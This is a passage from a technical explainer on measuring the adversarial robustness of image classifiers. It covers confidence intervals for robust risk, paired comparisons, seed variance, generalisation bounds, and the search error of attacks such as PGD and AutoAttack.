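| 100 of 10,000 | 0% to 2.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The difference is largest when failures are rare, because a proportion near 0 or 1 varies less than one near a half, and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this.

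These intervals apply to one budget chosen in advance. The curve of robust risk against budget is a cumulative distribution function, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin as Hoeffding's at every budget simultaneously. With 10,000 inputs, the entire estimated curve is within 1.36 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Adversarial severity is harder to estimate because it averages only over the failures. If 500 of 10,000 inputs fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 6% of the budget.

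### Rare failures

The 1.96 rule is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. With 2 failures in 100, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, while the exact interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With no failures, the rule gives an interval of zero width, as if 100 successes proved that the classifier never fails. Langford regards this false certainty as much worse than an impossible negative limit, and recommends the exact calculation.

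If the true risk is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. This upper bound falls to 5% when $p=\ln(20)/n$, or about $3/n$. Zero failures in 10,000 inputs are therefore compatible with a risk of about 0.03%, or 300 failures per million inputs. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million inputs without a failure.

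A test set can also miss a type of input entirely. If a certain kind of image occurs once in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a test set of 10,000 contains none. Even if the classifier always fails on such images, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the risk. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* makes a related argument that an average, such as a robust accuracy of 90%, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. It proposes searching for those inputs and treating a failure as more severe if a smaller perturbation causes it. Such a search can reveal a serious failure but not how common that failure is, because the inputs found are not a random sample.

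### Comparing two classifiers

Evaluators usually test competing classifiers on the same inputs, so treating the two results as independent wastes information. Suppose classifier A fails on 3,000 of 10,000 inputs and classifier B on 2,900. If the results came from separate test sets, the 1-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points, too wide to tell which classifier is better.

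Now suppose that both tests used the same inputs, that 2,800 inputs defeated both classifiers, 200 defeated only A and 100 defeated only B. The 2,800 shared failures and the 6,900 shared successes contribute nothing to the difference. With $a$ failures by A alone and $b$ by B alone, the estimated difference and its standard deviation are

$$\frac{a-b}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

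The margin is now about 0.34 points, so B is clearly better. McNemar's test supports the same conclusion. It computes the probability that 300 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 200 to 100, which is about 1 in 100 million.

Pairing helps less if the classifiers fail on different inputs. With 1,500 shared failures, 1,500 by A alone and 1,400 by B alone, the totals are unchanged but the margin is 1.06 points. Two published robust accuracies are therefore not enough for the best comparison, which also requires the outcome for each input, or at least the counts $a$ and $b$.

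*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight training methods on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. Under the strongest attack in the paper, five of the methods have robust accuracies between 51.74% and 52.17%. The unpaired margin of error for the difference between two of these figures is about 1.4 points, so the totals alone aren't enough to rank these methods. The best method reached 54.56% and the runner-up 53.10%, a lead barely larger than the margin.

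#### One network or a training method

Even a clear difference between two trained networks does not show that one training method is better than another. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so repeating it with a different seed produces a different network whose robust risk may differ.

Published figures often include a "±" that describes variation between seeds, not sampling error. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 48.12 ± 0.35% for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where 0.35 is the standard deviation over three seeds. The 95% margin for sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 1 percentage point. The spread between seeds does not include all of that error, because an unusually easy test set raises every network's score.

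Variation between seeds can be much larger. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then measured the share of 100 test images for which a verification program could prove that no admissible perturbation changes the label. The networks' standard accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but at an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the proved shares averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. None of the eleven earlier papers they surveyed reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

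The small number of test images can't explain the spread on the digits. If all ten networks had the same chance of passing on each image and the outcomes were independent, 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The evidence is weaker for Le and Cao's second dataset, photographs of Mars's surface, where the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six budgets. Chance could account for much of that spread. It would also help explain why robustness on one half of the Mars images correlated only weakly with robustness on the other half, with a correlation as low as 0.31, compared with more than 0.96 for the digits.

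### When the binomial model fails

#### Choosing a classifier by its test score

Testing many classifiers on one test set and reporting only the best result can substantially understate robust risk. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a robust risk of 30% and fail independently on 10,000 inputs. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.9 points too low on average, which is as large as the usual margin of error. The bias is smaller if the classifiers fail on many of the same inputs, as may happen with successive checkpoints from one training run.

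If the list of candidates was fixed in advance, a wider interval solves the problem. Dividing the permitted 5% error probability among 100 candidates raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.36 to 2.04 points, and the 100 intervals then all hold at once with 95% confidence. This does not work when researchers design each new model in response to earlier test results, because the list then depends on the test data. A safer method is to select on a separate validation set and use the test set once.

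Le and Cao raise this problem as an objection to training with many seeds and keeping the most robust network, which they call tuning after validation. The objection is correct if the same inputs are used to select the network and to compute the reported figure. But testing the chosen network on fresh inputs would give an unbiased estimate of its risk, however lucky its seed was. Their own experiment also reused test data in a small way, since they stopped training once test accuracy reached a threshold and then took the 100 images from the same test set.

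#### Dependent inputs

Independence is the one assumption in this model that Langford calls unverifiable. In his weather-prediction example, well-separated days are roughly independent, but neighbouring days often are not. Video creates a similar problem for image classifiers. If 10,000 frames come from 100 clips and every frame in a clip has the same outcome, the test contains only 100 independent results. At a risk of 30%, the margin is about 9 points instead of 0.9. The estimate is still unbiased if the clips are a random sample, but the usual interval is far too narrow.

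#### A different population

A confidence interval applies only to the population the test inputs were drawn from. It does not bound a classifier's risk in a hospital with different scanners or on roads with different weather, and drawing a larger test set from the same population does not change this.

Some knowledge of how far the populations differ makes a limited conclusion possible. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, measure the difference by the smallest average distance $\mu$ that inputs must move to turn one population into the other. For classification, suppose that inputs keep their labels as they move. Then for any distance $r$,

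$$R_{\text{new}}(f)\ \le\ R_{\text{rob}}(f,r)+\frac{\mu}{r}.$$

Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the standard risk in the new population and $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust risk in the old one. An input that moves by at most $r$ can cause an error only if it already counted as a robust failure at budget $r$. At most a share $\mu/r$ of inputs can move more than $r$, since otherwise the average distance would exceed $\mu$. If $\mu=0.01$ and the robust risk at 0.1 is 5%, the standard risk in the new population is at most 15%. By the same reasoning, the new robust risk at budget $\varepsilon$ is at most the old robust risk at $\varepsilon+r$ plus $\mu/r$. The evaluator has to know or assume $\mu$ to use the bound.

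### Learning a robust classifier takes more data

A test set of 10,000 inputs can measure a classifier's robust risk to within about one percentage point, regardless of how much training data is needed to make that risk low. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues show that a low robust risk can require much more training data than a low standard risk.

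In this example, two equally common classes of $d$-dimensional inputs are normally distributed around $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, and the standard deviation of each feature is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with a standard risk of at most 1%. The classifier's weights are the example multiplied by its label. For L-infinity budgets $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, averaging this product over a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust risk of at most 1%.

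No learning method can do much better, even with any type of classifier and unlimited computation. If $\theta$ is drawn at random and the number of examples is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every method has an expected robust risk of nearly 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer.

The difference follows from the formula for linear classifiers. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up a new input's weighted features, so the standard risk is below 0.01%. An L-infinity adversary prevents this cancellation by moving each feature in the direction that does the most harm. The noise roughly quadruples the average size of the weights, so an adversary with a budget of 0.25 can cancel the whole signal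 and raise the robust risk to about 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces the robust risk to about 0.03%.

Robustness requires more extra data for some populations than for others. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose features are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Handwritten digits are close to this case because most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of digit images needed to train a robust network, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian result assumes that the learner knows nothing about $\theta$ beforehand, and the paper notes that real images may have less noise or a structure a learner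 can exploit.

#### The gap between training and test data

A network's robust accuracy can be much lower on test data than on training data, a difference called the robust generalization gap. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. An evaluator who used the training images would have estimated the robust risk at a few percent, when it was more than 50%. On handwritten digits, the gap was small and robust test accuracy was around 90%.

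More recently, Luo and colleagues measured smaller gaps, of 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 across their eight methods and 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet. These are differences between the results of a ten-step attack on training and test images, so they may not equal the differences in true robust risk.

A network can have a small gap without being robust. A constant classifier, for example, would have almost no gap. The method with the smallest CIFAR-10 gap had a robust accuracy of 61.9% on test images under that attack, which implies only about 65% on training images. Its gap is smaller than the 2018 network's, but much of the difference comes from lower robust accuracy on the training data, although the networks and attacks also differ.

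In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data raised robust test accuracy for all eight methods, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, which agrees with the theory that robustness needs more data. The gap shrank for six methods but grew for the other two, even though both became more robust. These results suggest using the gap to diagnose overfitting and robust test accuracy to compare classifiers.

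### Bounds that hold for every classifier at once

The binomial interval fails on training data because the classifier depends on that data. A uniform bound still holds there because it limits the error for every classifier in a chosen class at once, including the one training selects. Khim and Loh (2019) prove such bounds for robust risk in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. They replace each classifier's score with its worst value under perturbation, which turns the robust risk into an ordinary risk. They then calculate the Rademacher complexity of the resulting functions, which measures how closely the class can fit random labels of +1 and −1. A class that can fit random labels well can also fit accidents of the training data.

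For linear classifiers under an L-infinity budget, the following holds for the whole class with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_{\text{rob}}\le \hat L_{\text{rob}}+\frac{2M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat L_{\text{rob}}$ is the average worst-case loss on the training data, using a loss between 0 and 1 that is never below the 0-1 loss but changes gradually with the score. $M_2$ and $M_1$ bound the L2 and L1 norms of the weights, and $B$ bounds the L2 norm of the inputs. Only the third term is new compared with the bound for ordinary risk, and it shrinks at the same rate, $1/\sqrt n$.

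For example, with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on the 0–1 scale, a budget of 8/255 and weights with an L2 norm of at most 1, the inputs' L2 norm and the weights' L1 norm are both at most $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. At 95% confidence, the three added terms are 49.6, 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points. The adversary adds only 0.8 points, but the total of about 52 points makes the bound nearly useless as an estimate. A separate test set of 10,000 images would give a margin of 1.36 points.

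Khim and Loh's bound for neural networks is looser in another way, because it lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each path through the network, while a real adversary has to use the same one for all of them. It also multiplies the norms of the weights in every layer, and the product can be very large in a deep network. Uniform bounds help explain which properties of a class, such as a large L1 norm, make it need more data, but a test set gives a much better estimate for a particular classifier. Dobriban and colleagues similarly call results that must cover every possible population more conservative than results for a specific one.

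### Estimating the risk from training data alone

For some learning methods, the training data can give a useful interval without a separate test set. Campi and colleagues prove this for methods that minimise a convex function plus a penalty for each training example they fail to fit. Their main example is support vector regression, which predicts a number by fitting a band around the data. A prediction fails if the actual value lies outside the band, and the adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed change to a data point puts it outside.

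The interval depends on the adversarial complexity, the number $k$ of training points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- Some admissible change puts the point outside the band.
- The point, or one of the altered copies of it used in training, lies exactly on the band's edge.

The first condition counts failures on the training data. The second corrects for overfitting by counting the successful points that help determine the band. Deleting any of the remaining points would leave the band unchanged, so they serve almost as fresh test data. Campi and colleagues solve a polynomial equation to convert $k$ and the number of training points $N$ into lower and upper bounds on the risk. Both bounds approach $k/N$ as $N$ grows.

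In one simulated example with 500 points, an ordinary predictor had a complexity of 24, which put its risk between 1.6% and 11% at 99.99% confidence. Seeing 24 failures on 500 separate test points would give a range of roughly 2% to 10% at the same confidence, so the estimate made without a test set was almost as precise. A predictor trained on altered copies of the points had a complexity of 7 and a risk of at most 5.5%.

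They also used measurements from a remotely piloted NASA model aircraft. They trained on 1,350 points from 12 flights and obtained an adversarial risk between 4.8% and 12.0% for an ordinary predictor, and between 0.2% and 2.9% for a robust one. Data from four other flights gave estimates of 7.6% and 1.4%, inside the two intervals. This is weak confirmation, because they got the estimates by multiplying the observed failure rates by four, and they hope that the errors in this approximation cancel.

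The theorem requires independent training points and a convex training problem, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the population. A new point, or one of its altered copies, must also have zero probability of lying exactly on the edge of any given band. The lower limit requires that the altered copies used in training come from admissible changes. Calculating $k$ requires knowing, for each training point, whether any admissible change makes it fail, which is the same information assumed here for test inputs.

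Campi and colleagues expect to extend the method to classification, but acknowledge that the zero-probability condition is harder to guarantee when the output is one of a few labels. Directly minimising the number of classification errors is also a non-convex problem, as is training a deep network. The theorem therefore does not cover the image classifiers on public leaderboards, whose robust risk still has to be estimated on separate test data.

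## Search error: why attacks understate the risk

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of robust risk only if the evaluator knows which inputs fail. One admissible perturbation that produces a wrong label proves that an input fails, but proving that it doesn't requires ruling out every admissible perturbation. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, for example, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can be set to as many as 17 levels, which allows up to 17^3072 altered images, a number with 3,780 digits.

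### What an attack can prove

When an attack finds a harmful perturbation, anyone can check it by measuring its size and running the classifier once, but a failed attack shows only that the perturbations it tried were harmless.

The check should use the image as the classifier would receive it. Attacks often produce fractional pixel values, and rounding them to whole numbers can undo a perturbation. Bastani and colleagues found that 8.3% of the adversarial examples that one search algorithm produced for handwritten digits were no longer adversarial after rounding.

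Let $\hat A$ be the share of test inputs on which an attack succeeds, counting any input that the classifier already mislabels. Over many test sets, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A]=R_{\text{rob}}-\Pr[\text{a harmful perturbation exists, but the attack misses it}].$$

The subtracted probability is the search error. It is never negative, so on average an attack gives a figure at or below the true risk. Adding test inputs does not reduce the search error. Suppose the robust risk is 50% and an attack finds four out of five failures, so that it reports about 40%. The usual 95% interval is about 39% to 41% with 10,000 inputs and 39.9% to 40.1% with a million, so the larger test set narrows the interval around 40% rather than the true 50%. The lower end of such an interval is still a valid lower limit on the robust risk, but the upper end is a limit only on the rate of failures this attack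 would find.

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk under one attack the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(f,a)=R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_a(f),$$

where $R_a(f)$ is the population risk under attack $a$. In the example, the obscurity is 10 percentage points. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the true risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower limit. If a second attack raises the measured risk from 40% to 47%, the obscurity to the first was at least 7 points, apart from sampling error.

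Obscurity depends on the classifier as well as the attack, so it can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. If classifier A has a robust risk of 50% and an obscurity of 5 points, and B has a risk of 60% and an obscurity of 25 points, the estimated risks are 45% for A and 35% for B, which makes B look more robust than A. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any test, whether the chosen attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. They argue that this is easier to judge than whether any exist.

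### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It treats the search as an optimisation problem and looks for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With an L-infinity budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
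2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for each input value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the return to the permitted set,

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

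Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If raising the value always raises the loss, the attack moves it to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. The next step would take it to 130, which exceeds the budget, so the attack returns it to 128.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with two labels, this step reaches the exact worst case because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so one step can miss almost all adversarial examples. On one digit classifier, Bastani and colleagues found that a single step of 20/255 produced one adversarial example from 10,000 test images, while a more careful search found them for about 7% of the images.

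Taking more steps helps, but only up to a point. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that attacks on an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255 needed a median of three steps to succeed, although some images needed thousands. But the attack often falls into a cycle, such as jumping between two points on the edge of the budget. With a fixed step size, each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same sequence forever. A run of 1,000 steps may therefore have tried only a few different images.

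### Three sources of error

Xia and colleagues trace the error through four versions of the risk, each easier to calculate than the one before:

- $R_1$ is the worst-case risk over all images that look the same to a person.
- $R_2$ is the worst-case risk over a norm ball, which is the robust 0-1 risk.
- $R_3$ is the risk at the point in the ball where a substitute loss, such as cross-entropy, is highest.
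- $R_4$ is the risk at the point that the attack actually reaches.

The difference $R_1-R_2$ comes from the choice of admissible perturbations and is not a search error. The difference $R_2-R_3$, the loss gap, arises because gradient attacks maximise a substitute for the 0-1 loss. They cannot use the 0-1 loss itself because it is constant except where the label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The difference $R_3-R_4$, the optimiser gap, arises because the attack may not find the highest point of the substitute loss.

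Xia and colleagues compare obscurity with the optimiser gap alone. But under the 0-1 loss, Uesato and colleagues' definition of obscurity gives $R_2-R_4$, which also includes the loss gap.

All four risks are averages over the whole population, so the analysis leaves out sampling error. Including it for a test set gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}-\hat A=\underbrace{(R_2-R_3)+(R_3-R_4)}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{(R_4-\hat A)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

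#### A point with high loss and the right label

Xia and colleagues illustrate the loss gap with a small classifier that has two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and three labels. Its scores are

$$z_0=0.2u+0.8v,\qquad z_1=0.9u+0.4v,\qquad z_2=0.3u+0.9v,$$

and it picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the input is $(-0.6, 0.5)$, the correct label is 0 and the L-infinity budget is 0.1.

| Point | $z_0$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Label chosen | Cross-entropy |
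|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.5), the original | 0.28 | −0.34 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.927 |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | 0.22 | −0.29 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.952 |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.38 | −0.21 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.942 |

The cross-entropy is highest at $(-0.5, 0.4)$, where the classifier is still right. At $(-0.5, 0.6)$ it is wrong, although the cross-entropy is lower. Cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong labels together become more probable, even if none of them overtakes the correct one. Moving to $(-0.5, 0.4)$ makes label 1 more probable, but only label 2 can overtake the correct label within this budget, and it does so when $u+v$ is positive.

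Throughout the budget, cross-entropy rises as $u$ increases and as $v$ decreases. PGD therefore goes from the original input to $(-0.5, 0.4)$ and stays there, however many steps it takes. An attack can avoid this by maximising the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

$$\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y.$$

From the original input, this loss rises as both values increase, so PGD goes to $(-0.5, 0.6)$ and succeeds. The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score, so using it removes the loss gap except when there are ties. With two labels, cross-entropy has no loss gap either, because it always rises with the margin loss.

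The example also shows that the optimiser gap can be negative. The classifier assigns a wrong label in one eighth of the permitted square. An attack that starts at a random point in that region succeeds immediately if the evaluator checks the starting point, while a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would fail. Only the sum of the two gaps is guaranteed not to be negative.

The loss also matters for real networks. Xia and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity budget of 0.024, about 6/255. Five attacks that used cross-entropy left robust accuracies between 61.6% and 62.9%. Adding 21 other losses reduced these to between 55.8% and 57.8%. Part of the drop may come from running 110 attacks instead of five. But Xia and colleagues also found failed attacks that raised the cross-entropy as much as successful ones did. In the most extreme of these, the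 probability was spread over several wrong labels, none of which dominated.

### Gradients that give no direction

Gradient masking, which can happen by accident, occurs when a classifier's gradients are useless to an attack even though harmful perturbations exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels but can stop PGD. For example, if the correct label's score leads by 0.2, the lead becomes 200. The probability of a wrong label is then around $e^{-200}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is also rounded to zero, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

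For one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate result. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, describes the same problem in recent software. It traces the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in networks that often gave answers with 100% confidence, and overcomes them with a different loss. It also reports an attack whose results did not change steadily in one direction as the budget grew. Robust risk cannot fall when the budget grows, so an attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget must be missing failures.

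Some defences include a processing step, such as image compression, that has no useful gradient. An attack can then estimate gradients from a substitute for that step, or use none at all. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several compression defences in this way. One performed well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against the alternatives. Another remained robust, and its own gradients usually gave the strongest attack or close to it, which suggests that its robustness did not come mainly from gradient masking. At a budget of 16/255, however, the substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so using only its own gradients would have understated the risk.

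### A network tuned to one search

Training a network on an attack's results can also make that attack less effective. Bastani and colleagues showed this with LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, at an L-infinity budget of 20/255. They compared two searches for the nearest adversarial example. The older one, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label.

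Their own search relies on the structure of the network, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Around every image is a region where no unit switches between these two states, so the scores there are linear functions of the pixels. Standard software can therefore find the exact nearest point in that region where the second most probable label wins, by solving a linear program. A nearer adversarial example may exist outside the region or have a different label. The search can therefore overestimate pointwise robustness and undercount failures, but it never errs in the other direction.

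They then fine-tuned copies of LeNet by continuing its training with adversarial examples added to the data. The table shows the results after two rounds.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Adversarial frequency, older search | Adversarial frequency, Bastani and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned with the older search | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
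| Fine-tuned with Bastani and colleagues' search | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

On the original network, the new search found more than five times as many failures as the older one. Which fine-tuned network looks more robust also depends on the search. The network tuned on the older search's examples has the lower failure rate under that search (0.99% against 1.12%), but the higher one under the new search (6.97% against 5.03%).

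The 0.13-point lead is only 13 images out of 10,000, which could be chance, but the lead in the other direction is 194 images. The first two rows show a clearer sign of overfitting. After fine-tuning with the older search, that search found a quarter fewer failures (99, down from 132), but the new search still found 697, down from 715.

Search error also biases adversarial severity, but the bias can be in either direction. A weak search overestimates the distance to each failure, which raises the average. It also misses some failures, and if those lie near the edge of the budget, leaving them out lowers the average. On the original LeNet, the older search gave a severity of 11.9 steps and the better one gave 12.4.

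### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues applied stronger attacks to several published defences. They first repeated the original kind of test, then used an attack suited to each defence. Perturbation budgets are given in L-infinity steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
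|---|---|---|---|
| Network that removes perturbations (guided denoiser) | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | Below 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Moving images towards more probable ones (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | About 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | Just under 47% |

The guided denoiser had won a competition for defences against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. Its developers tested it by building adversarial images against the undefended classifier and passing them through the denoiser. These images failed because the denoiser had changed the function the attacker needed to fool. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The defence's obscurity to the original attack was therefore 75 points.

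The attack on random resizing used the average gradient over many random choices. The attacks on JPEG compression and PixelDefend used SPSA, which needs no gradient from the network. SPSA changes all the input values slightly in a random pattern, compares the resulting loss with the loss for the opposite pattern, and averages many such comparisons to estimate a good direction for changing the input.

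Adversarial training held up much better. Accuracy under SPSA alone was 51%, higher than under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive". Both attacks may have missed the same perturbations.

### Four attacks in one

Choosing a suitable attack for each defence takes skill, and people who test their own defences may not look hard enough for failures. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An input counts as a failure if any of them succeeds.

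**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size over 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Each step also keeps part of the previous one, which helps the attack escape cycles.

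**Auto-PGD with a ratio of scores.** This attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the network's raw scores. In its basic form, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, so large scores can't hide the direction. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time, and tries nine of them.

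**FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than raising the loss within a fixed budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong one as a flat surface, moves towards that surface, and repeats. It also tries nine wrong labels.

**Square Attack** uses random search with only the classifier's scores and makes at most 5,000 attempts. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it directly.

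Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining one, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. All nine results for classifiers with random components were also lower, seven of them by more than 10 points.

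The next table gives the robust accuracies that Mądry et al., Pang et al., Atzmon et al. and Xiao et al. published for four CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of about 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
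| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack rarely succeeds against Pang and colleagues' network, but another attack succeeds on every image. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and random search works best. Accuracy on this network is lower under all the attacks combined than under any single one, because different attacks succeed on different images.

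AutoAttack is still only a search, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. For one of the digit classifiers, robust accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack and provably at least 93.32%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. Most of the networks they tested had no such guarantee.

### How adequate current attacks are

AutoAttack remains the standard tool (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Recent studies suggest that its search error is small for many adversarially trained networks but can be large for other classifiers, and that weaker attacks are reliable only for some types of classifier.

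*Stop Walking in Circles!* tested the robust ImageNet models on the public leaderboard and found that ordinary PGD usually came within one point of the leaderboard's combination of attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the BETA attack matched AutoAttack's results without repeated restarts. Agreement between attacks is reassuring but not proof, since they may all miss the same adversarial examples.

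Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The accuracies it reports are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Search error may not explain the whole difference, because the margin for sampling error with 2,500 images is nearly 2 points. Every model was tested on the same images, so an easy sample would raise all the accuracies together.

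For networks without robust training, a short attack can greatly understate the risk. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with an L2 budget of 0.25. They ran PGD for 10 steps and then for 200, with five restarts for each of two step sizes. After 10 steps, ViT-B/16 kept the correct label on 60.1% of the images it had initially classified correctly, but after 200 steps it did so on only 8.4%. Between 10 and 200 steps, 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points, though one lost only 2.

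The 10-step result did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Huang and colleagues' drift measure had a correlation of 0.811 with that loss. To calculate drift, they record how much a one-step attack and a 10-step attack each reduce the correct label's lead over its closest rival, then divide the difference by the reduction a linear approximation predicts. If the prediction is 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.5, the drift is 0.5. High drift means the attack gained a lot after its first step, and networks with high drift tended to lose more when the attack continued further.

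Drift helps evaluators decide which networks need a longer test, but it doesn't replace that test. The 200-step attack took 41 hours of GPU time, against about 2 for the 10-step attack. If an evaluator could run the longer attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would include 11 of the 17 that collapsed, while choosing by the 10-step result would include 5. Even 200 steps were not always enough. In a group of high-drift images from five networks, a 500-step attack defeated 27.9% of those that had survived 200 steps.

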